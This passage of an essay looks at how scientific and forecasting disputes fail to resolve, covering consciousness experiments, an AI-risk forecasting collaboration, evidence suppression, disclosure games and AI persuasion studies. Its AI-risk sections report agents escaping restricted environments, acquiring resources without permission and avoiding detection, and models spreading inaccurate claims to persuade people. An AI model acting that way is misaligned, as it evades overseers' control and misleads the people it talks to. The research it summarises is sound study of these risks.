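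The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists have other ways to check a detector. They fed pulses of known energy into the bars, and the critics' method of analysis detected these better than Weber's did. Collins answered that such pulses are a fair test only if real waves resemble them, which was part of the dispute. But Franklin also pointed to a mistake that shows Weber's method was bad, whatever gravitational waves are like. Weber had reported signals at the same moment in one of his bars and a bar in another laboratory. The two laboratories had used different time standards, so the recordings he matched were made about four hours apart and could not have contained real coincidences.

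Later physicists dealt with the regress by testing the whole procedure beforehand. In 2010 a few people at LIGO, a much more sensitive detector, secretly added a false signal to the data. The analysts found it and drafted a paper before they learned it was false. So when LIGO picked up a wave in 2015, its physicists already had good reason to think they would recognise one.

Duffy had tried something similar by taking along people whom flat-earthers trusted. It worked for those who went. But the people at home had never agreed to believe whatever Campanella reported, and they stopped trusting him when he reported a midnight sun.

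### Two theories of consciousness

Unlike Wallace and Hampden, the scientists in the Cogitate Consortium had plenty of help agreeing on a test. They wanted to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Supporters of this theory expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

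Supporters of both theories approved the design and the predictions in advance, and laboratories that belonged to neither side collected the data. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for half a second, one second or a second and a half. It recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, with magnetic sensors around the head, and with electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in people with epilepsy. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2025:

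| What the consortium looked for | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what the person sees | The prefrontal cortex must be included | The back of the brain is enough | Both areas revealed the kind of picture, but the prefrontal cortex revealed little about some details, such as which way a face was turned |
| How activity follows the picture over time | A burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no second burst |
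| Which areas synchronise | The front with visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back with each other, for as long as the picture is visible | Some synchrony between front and back, but no lasting synchrony within the back |

Each theory had some successes and at least one clear failure. Neither Dehaene nor Tononi gave up his theory. Supporters of the workspace theory could say people may not have paid attention to a picture's disappearance, in which case no second burst should be expected. Supporters of integrated information theory could say the implanted electrodes were too sparse to pick up the synchrony.

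Other researchers were much angrier than the two sides were with each other. The consortium presented its first results in June 2023, and some news reports gave the impression that integrated information theory was ahead. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiment had tested predictions with little logical connection to the theory's central claims. If they were right, people could learn little about the theory from the experiment, whether the predictions succeeded or failed.

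### Blaming another assumption

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty in 1906. A theory rarely predicts anything without *auxiliary assumptions* about the instruments, the conditions and much else. If the prediction fails, the scientist can deduce that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

Suppose a supporter of the workspace theory is 90% sure of the theory and, independently, 60% sure that people consciously notice a picture disappearing. If both are true there must be a second burst, and there isn't one. That rules out one combination and leaves three:

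- theory true, assumption false: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- theory false, assumption true: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- theory false, assumption false: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

If a missing burst is equally likely in all three, her new probability for the theory is 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or 0.78. A critic who starts at 20% for the theory and shares her view of the assumption can do the same sum:

| | Theory, before and after | Assumption, before and after |
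|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.90 → 0.78 | 0.60 → 0.13 |
| Critic | 0.20 → 0.09 | 0.60 → 0.55 |

The supporter mostly blames the assumption and the critic hardly blames it at all, though both have reasoned correctly from the same result. But if the supporter had been 95% sure of the assumption beforehand, her probability for the theory would have fallen to 0.31. So it helps to check the assumptions first, or at least to write down how much each side trusts them.

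Researchers in INTREPID, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, ran into the same trouble while designing their experiments. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a report on one of those experiments, explains that an experiment may test one theory directly while its rivals need auxiliary assumptions to make a prediction, which leaves their supporters with little confidence in it. Looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can also push researchers towards questions that matter little to any of the theories. The signatories of the open letter said something similar about Cogitate.

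Blaming an assumption is sometimes right. In 1838 Samuel Rowbotham, the writer whose ideas Hampden followed, waded into the Old Bedford River and held a telescope about eight inches above the water. He watched a boat with a five-foot flag travel six miles without losing sight of it. On a globe, the flag should have been more than 11 feet below his line of sight by then. Believers in a globe blame the air just above the water, which can bend light enough to carry it round the curve. They can test this explanation because the effect is weaker higher up. Wallace's line of sight was about 13 feet above the water, and the curve was visible at that height.

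Astronomers have done the same, with opposite results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, he blamed another unseen planet, but there was none. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's replaced it. Nobody could have distinguished the two cases from the failed predictions alone, so astronomers had to look for the planets.

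### Eight weeks on AI risk

In Cogitate, the two sides could at least name experiments whose results might count against their views. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together people who struggled to name such tests. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

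*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together people concerned about AI risk and sceptics. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew about AI. The sceptical group consisted of two domain experts and nine superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events over a year or two. Both groups read, wrote, forecast and held video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

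| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small movement had little to do with argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them cited the new attention that governments and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, and only one mentioned something that sounds like a point from the discussions, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as that group did.

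The participants' main task was to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. A crux here was a question whose answer could be expected to shift people's forecasts, even if it did not change anyone's mind completely. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the most promising, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did.

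The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues work through the forecasts of a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

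| | Chance of this finding | Catastrophe, now | If METR finds it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

If METR finds all three abilities, the gap between them grows from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 19. Averaged over both possibilities, the gap shrinks by roughly one point. Using a logarithmic measure, Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that this question, their best crux, would reduce the disagreement by 5.35%. Most of the reduction would come from Yael becoming less worried rather than Blake becoming more worried.

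Part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect to be persuaded that it is much higher. If they saw more than a 10% chance of soon raising their forecast to 1% or higher, their forecast would already have to be above 0.1%. The same rule applies to anyone who is nearly certain of something, however open-minded they are.

People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes considering whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030, their median forecast of a catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, it was 17%, lower than the forecast they had started with. Some said that an early disaster would frighten governments into acting. Concerned participants had also mostly not expected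 new AI policies to affect their forecasts much, but several lowered them that spring because of the political response to GPT-4.

In 2023, years in advance, one sceptic listed the reasons a positive finding from METR need not worry him. The models might only just have the three abilities, they might never use them outside a test, and people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. These reasons are reasonable, but they are also the kind of auxiliary assumptions Duhem had in mind, and it is much better to hear them before the finding than after it.

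### What has happened to the cruxes

Most of the questions have until 2030 to resolve, but one may resolve early. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900, or a Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, so the proof that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 seems to meet the criterion. Formally, a panel has to judge whether the key pieces came from prompting an AI system.

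In 2023, the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2030. The median sceptic gave it 20%, so the less worried group was less surprised when it happened. By their own earlier forecasts, the proof should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant had put that risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic had put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. Both groups can therefore accept that AI solved the problem and still disagree about the risk as before.

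The question about METR still appears to be open. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models in 2025 on 86 tasks involved in self-replication, such as obtaining money and computers and copying a model's files. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but could do many parts of the process and were improving quickly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated, examined the risk that AI agents might go rogue inside the companies that build them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) sorted incidents by how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. Its examples of overreach include breaking out of a restricted environment and acquiring resources without permission. These resemble parts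 of the crux, but the crux requires all three abilities together, in conditions close to the real world.

Short-term forecasts have not shown which group is more likely to be right about the long term. In 2022 the same institute ran a larger tournament, from which it later recruited the sceptics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to resolve. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the people with the best scores were no more or less worried about AI than the rest.

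Nobody has published new forecasts from the 22 participants. The closest substitute is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a May and June 2026 survey of different people on a different question. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow.

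### When there is no shared procedure

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect the two groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would destroy humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

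According to one concerned participant, sceptics multiply the probabilities of all the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of all the things that would have to go right for it to survive. With five independent steps at 50% each, the first method puts the chance of extinction at about 3% and the second at about 97%. No single finding about AI will settle which method people should use.

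The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that argument cannot resolve some disputes. People normally argue against a background of shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. In a *deep disagreement*, they differ over that background. In his example of abortion, people may agree on all the biological facts and still differ over whether a fetus has the moral status of a person. They can try to persuade each other in other ways, but Fogelin thought they lacked the shared background that arguing requires.

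Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that Fogelin had treated common ground as something people must have before they start arguing. Lugg thought they could build it as they go, by going back to whatever they do share and working out new procedures from there. Richard Feldman later added that even when neither side can win, both may have good reason to suspend judgment, which would also be a rational outcome.

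The AI-risk project supports Lugg up to a point. In two months, people with very different outlooks agreed on a definition of catastrophe, on dozens of precisely worded questions, and mostly on which way a finding by METR should move their estimates. But this common procedure covered the next few years and hardly touched the question they cared about. The concerned and sceptical participants also disagreed widely about whom to trust. If several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, and the median sceptic would not change theirs.

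Popa hopes that people can resolve even deep disagreements by experiencing facts together. Here the decisive fact would be either a catastrophe or the absence of one by 2100. The concerned group can't use a catastrophe to convince anyone, and most of the participants will not live to see 2100.

### How the cases were chosen

Four cases can show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often. Two of them involve flat-earthers, who are famous because evidence usually doesn't change their minds. The organisers of the AI-risk project deliberately chose people at the extremes: sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1%, and concerned people whom they expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. Nobody writes a paper when colleagues settle a disagreement by checking a figure.

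How participants are chosen also affects what we can infer when they don't change their minds. Some readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the project, reasoned that if careful people with good records spend 80 hours on the case for concern and remain unconvinced, it is probably weaker than its supporters think. Others objected that the organisers had picked the sceptics because they were already unconvinced. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the 2022 tournament, which did not select for scepticism and where the two sides also hardly changed each other's minds.

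Looking at more collaborations helps only if they include some that failed. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 adversarial collaborations and heard back from 29, who had worked on 13 of them. The respondents reported that scientists rarely abandoned their original theory but often came away with a better idea of when it holds. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Most thought the work was of high quality, and they reported few conflicts. But all 29 had finished or nearly finished a project. The survey has no replies from people who gave up halfway, and they are the most likely to have quarrelled over the test.

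The surveys and case studies also concentrate on the opponents, who have the most to lose by changing their minds. Walsh printed the referees' reports in *The Field*, and many people watched the sun go round at Union Glacier. Some of these readers and viewers must have been undecided, but nobody counted how many changed their minds.

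## How arguments and evidence mislead

Wallace and Duffy found it hard to change minds even with sound tests, but a rigged test can do it easily. Suppose Mary thinks a party is a success, John disagrees, and they agree to settle it by counting the guests in the whole house. John distracts Mary as they pass the door of a room where four guests are sitting. They count eight people in the other rooms, so Mary concedes that the party is not a success. If they had included the hidden room, they would have counted twelve, and John would have had to concede.

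Popa and Cârlan call this an *evidentiary fallacy*, a breach of the agreed procedure in which somebody fabricates or suppresses evidence, on purpose or not. Suppressing evidence means leaving out something that should count under the rules, such as the four guests, and fabricating it means bringing in something that shouldn't. If Mary and John had agreed not to count staff, Mary would fabricate evidence by passing off two waiters as guests.

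Pragma-dialectics uses "fallacy" for any breach of the rules of discussion, including threats, which are not mistakes in reasoning. Popa and Cârlan extend the term from the rules for arguing to the rules for examining evidence, so it covers this case even though Mary reasons well from the eight guests she has seen.

The definition ignores intent because if John had simply forgotten the room, they would still have counted eight and Mary would still have conceded by mistake. Intent matters more when we ask who is to blame. Popa and Cârlan hold both people responsible for mistakes they could have prevented, and neither responsible if, say, a bookcase hides the door completely. This seems harsh on Mary if John deliberately steered her past a door in plain sight. Intent also matters to her for a practical reason. After an honest mistake they only need to count again, but if John hid the room,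 she should also doubt what he told her about any rooms he checked alone.

Popa and Cârlan are less sure what to say if the missed room turns out to be empty. The total is then correct, although the two people counting guests have not searched the whole house as they agreed. It seems best to call this a fallacy too, because they were right only by luck. An empty room is also evidence, since by looking into it they would have learned that there were no more guests.

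### The Scribble Pen

In 2014 a company asked the public to fund the Scribble, a pen that would supposedly scan the colour of any object and mix ink to match. In its promotional video, an artist holds the pen against a red apple. A band of light on the pen turns the same red, and she draws with red ink. She then does the same with a green leaf and a blue mug.

No such pen existed. Popa and Cârlan explain that the film-makers chose the three reds in advance, used an ordinary pen with red ink and a simple light, and cut the shots together so that the apple's colour seemed to travel through the pen to the paper. A crowdfunding site eventually gave the company 24 hours to supply a better video. The company failed to do so, and the campaign ended after raising more than €320,000.

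Popa and Cârlan say that the footage was fabricated, while the narrator's claims were merely false. The difference matters because anyone who only heard the narrator would have known they were taking the company's word for it, but people who watched the video thought they had seen the pen work.

It is less obvious that the company broke an agreed procedure, since it never negotiated one with its viewers. Popa and Cârlan answer that this depends on convention. Everybody expects the joyful friends in a soft drink advertisement to be actors, so the advertiser breaks no rule by hiring them. But people expect a product demonstration to show the product working, unless a caption says that it is a simulation. Kickstarter, one of the sites the company used, also required people raising money for a gadget to show a real prototype. The company broke that rule, which counts as an agreed procedure even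 though the backers had no part in writing it.

### Pasteur, Pouchet and the hay

Popa and Cârlan's other real case is much harder to judge. From 1859 Félix Pouchet, a naturalist in Rouen, boiled hay in water to kill anything living in it. He let in only air he had purified or made artificially, and found mould growing there some days later. He concluded that life had arisen from dead matter. Louis Pasteur, who worked with yeast instead of hay and generally found no growth, replied that germs must have entered Pouchet's flasks from outside.

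Biologists now know that some bacteria in hay form spores that survive boiling. Crellin, in *The Problem of Heat Resistance of Micro-organisms*, credits John Tyndall's 1877 work with explaining much of the remaining difficulty in sterilising hay infusions. Popa and Cârlan therefore conclude that Pouchet unknowingly fabricated evidence because he left spores alive in a liquid that was supposed to be sterile. They accuse Pasteur of suppressing evidence because he did not report his results with hay.

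This accusation rests on *The germs of dissent* (2014), a chapter by Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, who do not claim to have found any such results. They reason that if Pasteur ever used hay, some of his flasks must have grown mould, and their "best guess" is that he dismissed such failures as mistakes. According to a letter from William Summers in *The New York Review of Books*, the historian Gerald Geison pointed out instead that Pasteur had failed to repeat Pouchet's experiments exactly as described. If Pasteur never boiled any hay, he had no results with hay to suppress, and at worst he skipped a test he should have done. Summers adds that Geison was criticizing the textbook idea of scientific method, not Pasteur. The molecular biologist Max Perutz, replying to Summers, denied that Pasteur had lapsed by the standards of his time.

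Pasteur did hold back some other results, from early experiments in which he collected air over a trough of mercury and most of his flasks grew mould. He later wrote that he had not published them because their implications were so serious that he suspected a hidden error. He then looked for the error and found it, although his suspicion looks like judging a test by its result, as in the experimenters' regress. *The Life Work of Pasteur* describes a public lecture in which he granted that Pouchet had taken care of everything Pouchet had thought of. Pouchet had overlooked the mercury, which collects dust from the air and can carry it into the apparatus. Pasteur's opponents could check this for themselves, whatever they believed about the origin of life.

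Popa and Cârlan also say that Pasteur and Pouchet agreed that about 100 °C was enough to sterilise an infusion, and had no reason to think otherwise. Raynaud gives good reason to doubt this in *La correspondance de F.-A. Pouchet avec les membres de l'Académie des Sciences* (1999). In January 1861 Pasteur showed that some germs survived in air heated to just under 120 °C, though not after half an hour at 130 °C. The zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards objected to Pouchet that 100 °C would not kill certain germs in hay. Pouchet's disciple Georges Pennetier reports that Pouchet responded by heating his material to 200 °C, 250 °C and more, and still found growth. No spore survives that, so those flasks must have been contaminated, as Pasteur believed, and heat-resistant spores can explain only some of Pouchet's results.

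Historians also disagree about the two commissions that the French Academy of Sciences set up to judge the matter. Popa and Cârlan describe the members as openly opposed to Pouchet. Raynaud read Pouchet's letters and found that he was on friendly terms with several members. Pierre Flourens, who sat on both commissions, sent Pouchet his affection, and Victor Coste, who sat on the first, had offered to collaborate with him on the reproduction of fish. Pouchet withdrew both times. In 1862 he left the contest after Milne-Edwards told him that he found Pasteur's experiments convincing. In 1864 Pouchet and his colleagues demanded a new commission and had its session postponed until June, but then refused to perform their experiments, so the commission saw only Pasteur's.

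These letters are good evidence against a conspiracy by Pasteur's friends, but they don't show that the members had open minds. People can be fond of a colleague and still be sure that he is wrong, and Milne-Edwards had more or less told Pouchet how he would vote. Pouchet and Pasteur never had a procedure that they both accepted, so neither can have committed an evidentiary fallacy as Popa and Cârlan define it. Pouchet made a mistake and Pasteur may have been too selective, but they did not break an agreement with each other.

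### Spotting a bad argument and a rigged test

People can catch a bad argument just by thinking about it, if they notice when a word changes its meaning, refuse premises they have no reason to grant, and think of counterexamples. Catching a rigged test requires knowing how the equipment works and how else it could have produced the same result. Popa and Cârlan compare this skill to a craft, which cheats use to rig tests.

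One example is the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century machine that seemed to play chess but had a man hidden inside. Before a game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet doors one at a time to show the clockwork, while the hidden player slid from side to side on a seat. Spectators saw most of the inside, but never all of it at once. A conjuror in the audience would have asked the exhibitor to open every door at once, even if a logician found nothing to object to.

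People who design a test can also tilt it without hiding anything. In a standard example from economics, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, reasons correctly, and convicts all 60. A more precise investigation would have cleared the innocent, but the prosecutor did not want one. So it matters who proposes the test, even when both sides accept it and nobody cheats.

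### Showing only the favourable results

An advocate can mislead with genuine evidence. Suppose researchers have run ten independent checks on a claim. Each check comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The advocate knows all ten results but shows the listener only three, all favourable.

If the listener takes them at face value, each one multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, the ratio of the two likelihoods:

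(0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7

A listener who began at even odds would now put the claim at 0.93. But suppose the advocate always shows three favourable results when there are three to show. Then the listener has learned only that at least three of the ten checks were favourable. The probability of this is 0.998 if the claim is true, and it is still 0.617 if the claim is false:

0.998 ÷ 0.617 ≈ 1.6

So the listener should go from 0.50 only to 0.62. The right conclusion depends on how many checks there were, which the three results themselves don't reveal:

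| Checks the advocate could choose from | Three favourable results multiply the odds by | Probability, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 0.51 |

Suppose an opponent reveals that the other seven checks were all unfavourable. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.7. Three of them cancel the favourable results, and the remaining four divide the original odds by about 30. The listener should end up at 0.03, although everything the advocate showed was true.

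An advocate might accurately report three of ten results and leave out the other seven. If the parties had agreed to look at all ten, this is an evidentiary fallacy, because the advocate has suppressed evidence. If they had agreed on nothing, the advocate has broken no rule, but the argument is still misleading. Requiring true statements is therefore not enough to protect the listener, who also needs to know how the advocate chose them. The same applies to accurate quotations, including those that AI debaters select.

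*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the medical literature on antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration, which drug companies must inform of their trials. The agency considered 38 of 74 trials positive, or about half, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, and 11 appeared in articles that made the results look positive. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded.

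### Why silence can be bad news

A listener who is suspicious enough may be able to force the advocate to show everything. Milgrom (1981) proved this in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't. The salesman may hide what he knows or describe it vaguely, but he can't say anything false, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids it.

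Imagine that quality runs from 1 to 5, that each level is equally likely, and that the salesman sells more when the buyer expects more. The buyer might begin by treating a silent salesman as average:

1. Average quality is 3, so a salesman whose product is a 4 or a 5 does better by proving it.
2. Silent salesmen now have products from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so one with a 3 speaks up too.
3. That leaves products of 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so one with a 2 also prefers to reveal it.
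4. Only the worst product remains, and the buyer can infer from silence that the quality is 1.

The buyer treats vague statements the same way. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she assumes that it only just meets it. So she learns the quality of every product without help from a competitor or a regulator.

This holds only under strong conditions. Milgrom notes that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Otherwise a salesman with bad news can pretend to have no news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines what happens when a seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. Suppose half of 100 products are good, and the test gives no result for 20 of them, 10 good and 10 bad. The sellers of the other 40 good products show their results, and the sellers of the other 40 bad ones stay silent, as do the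 20 with no result. Only 10 of the 60 silent sellers have good products, so a buyer should put the chance that a silent seller's product is good at one in six. That is too low for the sellers who honestly have no result, since half of their products are good, and too high for those hiding a bad one.

In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has limited time and can take in only a fixed number of results, fewer than the salesman has. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst result she has seen. This protects her from being fooled on average, but she no longer learns everything. *Strategic Argumentation* describes a listener who can verify each argument but not how many there are. A biased expert in that model exaggerates the case for one side but still reveals some of the arguments against it, so a speaker who admits a weakness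 may still be hiding others.

Real buyers also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran laboratory games in which senders with low numbers often kept them secret, and receivers who heard nothing guessed too high.

If listeners aren't suspicious enough, an opposing advocate may make up for it. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. It finds that a sophisticated listener who knows what the parties want and what facts they might have may not need competition. For a listener who lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can work if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For this condition to hold, Gentzkow and Kamenica write, at least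 one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

With the ten checks, this condition holds if the advocate wants the listener to believe the claim, the opponent wants the listener to doubt it, and both have all the results. Whenever the listener's estimate is too high, the opponent can lower it by showing what the advocate left out. But two companies that sell similar drugs may both prefer to keep quiet about a shared side effect, even though they compete for customers.

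The opponent must also have room to reply. If both sides face the same strict limit on how much they can show, the listener can learn nothing even when each presents its best true evidence. Suppose each side may show only three results, and each shows three in its favour. The listener can infer that between three and seven checks were favourable, but the probability of this is about 62% whether the claim is true or false. The full record might have been very informative, since seven favourable results would multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 30, and three would divide them by 30.

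### When nobody can check

All these results assume that the salesman can't lie. Economists use the term *cheap talk* for claims that a speaker can make without penalty and that the listener can't verify. If every salesman can call his product excellent, and all of them want to sell as much as possible, the buyer learns nothing from the claim. The buyer's suspicion no longer makes salesmen reveal the truth, because a salesman with a bad product can say whatever one with a good product would say.

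Cheap talk can still be informative when people want similar things. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an adviser can credibly say. In their best-known example, the truth is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the adviser wants the action to be slightly higher, say 0.1 higher. If the listener believed exact figures, the adviser would add 0.1, so the listener can't take them literally. But the adviser can credibly say "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest.

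The listener responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like an action of 0.4. That is equally far from both responses, so the adviser has no reason to prefer either word. Below 0.3 the adviser prefers "low", and above it "high". Nothing more precise than these two words is credible. If the adviser wants the action to be above the truth by 0.25 or more, even these two words are not credible, and the listener should ignore everything the adviser says.

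How much listeners learn also depends on whether speakers can commit to a way of reporting before they know the facts. Lizzeri, Frechette and Perego, in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, predict that commitment has opposite effects depending on whether listeners can verify what they hear. If they can't, commitment makes the speaker more believable, so listeners can learn more. If they can, the speaker may commit to staying silent about certain results. Listeners can then no longer infer the worst from silence, so they may learn less.

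### Facts that nobody looks up

Speakers often make factual claims that listeners could check but don't, which fall between disclosure and cheap talk. AI models can quickly produce such claims on almost any subject, and researchers have measured how well this persuades people.

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then tried to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation, while a control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic. The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of those who had initially believed their theory no longer did.

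A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. So people in this experiment changed their minds in response to claims that were almost all true. But the procedure didn't require them to check the claims, though they could have looked them up.

The original experiment could not show whether the facts or the model's patience and politeness persuaded people. *Just the Facts* (2025), a follow-up by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, varied the model's instructions. When the model was told to persuade without facts or evidence, the effect largely disappeared, while most other changes made little difference. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations from Change My View because the researchers assigned the strategies.

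Suppose somebody doubts that burning jet fuel could have brought down the Twin Towers, and a chatbot tells her that steel loses about half its strength at 600 °C, well below the temperature such a fire can reach. This is convincing by argument, though it is easily mistaken for convincing by evidence. She hasn't examined any steel. She has accepted a premise from a source that seems to know, as John did when he took Mary's word for the tenth guest. An equally plausible invented figure would have affected her in the same way. If she looks the figure up in an engineering handbook, she no longer depends on the chatbot for it.

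*Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether invented facts would work too. In the experiment, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which argued against the theory with some of them and for it with others. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar results. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less able to promote the theories.

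The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), is the *Science* experiment that Stafford describes. Nearly 77,000 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models simply told to persuade shifted ratings by about 8.3 points more than a control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by about 10.6, the most of any strategy compared. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point.

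Hackenburg and colleagues then used a language model to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to focus on facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Combining the most persuasive methods shifted opinions by nearly 16 points. These conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with about 16% across the whole study.

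When the researchers told one model to use false information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better, which suggests that people don't find false claims more persuasive than true ones. A more likely explanation is that people respond to the number of factual claims, and a model pushed to supply more of them runs out of accurate ones. The instruction to use facts may also have changed the models' arguments in other ways, so the study can't show exactly how much each extra claim contributed. The participants were also paid to take part, whereas most people can close the window when a chatbot starts arguing with them about politics. About 40% of the effect remained a month later.

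Milgrom's buyer would learn little from such a conversation. Her suspicion protects her only if the salesman can hide the truth but can't misstate it, and nothing prevented the models from misstating it. If nobody checks their claims, they are close to cheap talk, however precise the figures sound. Even a little checking would change this. If 30% of the claims in a conversation are inaccurate, a reader who checks three at random will find at least one inaccurate claim about two times in three.

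## How debate is meant to help people oversee AI systems

People can look up a chatbot's figure for the strength of steel, but they can do little to check a thousand pages of new mathematics or a program too large for anyone to read. This is also a problem in training, because developers train AI models partly by having people score their answers, and the models learn to produce whatever scores well. People who can't tell a good answer from one that merely looks good will reward both. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to evaluate.

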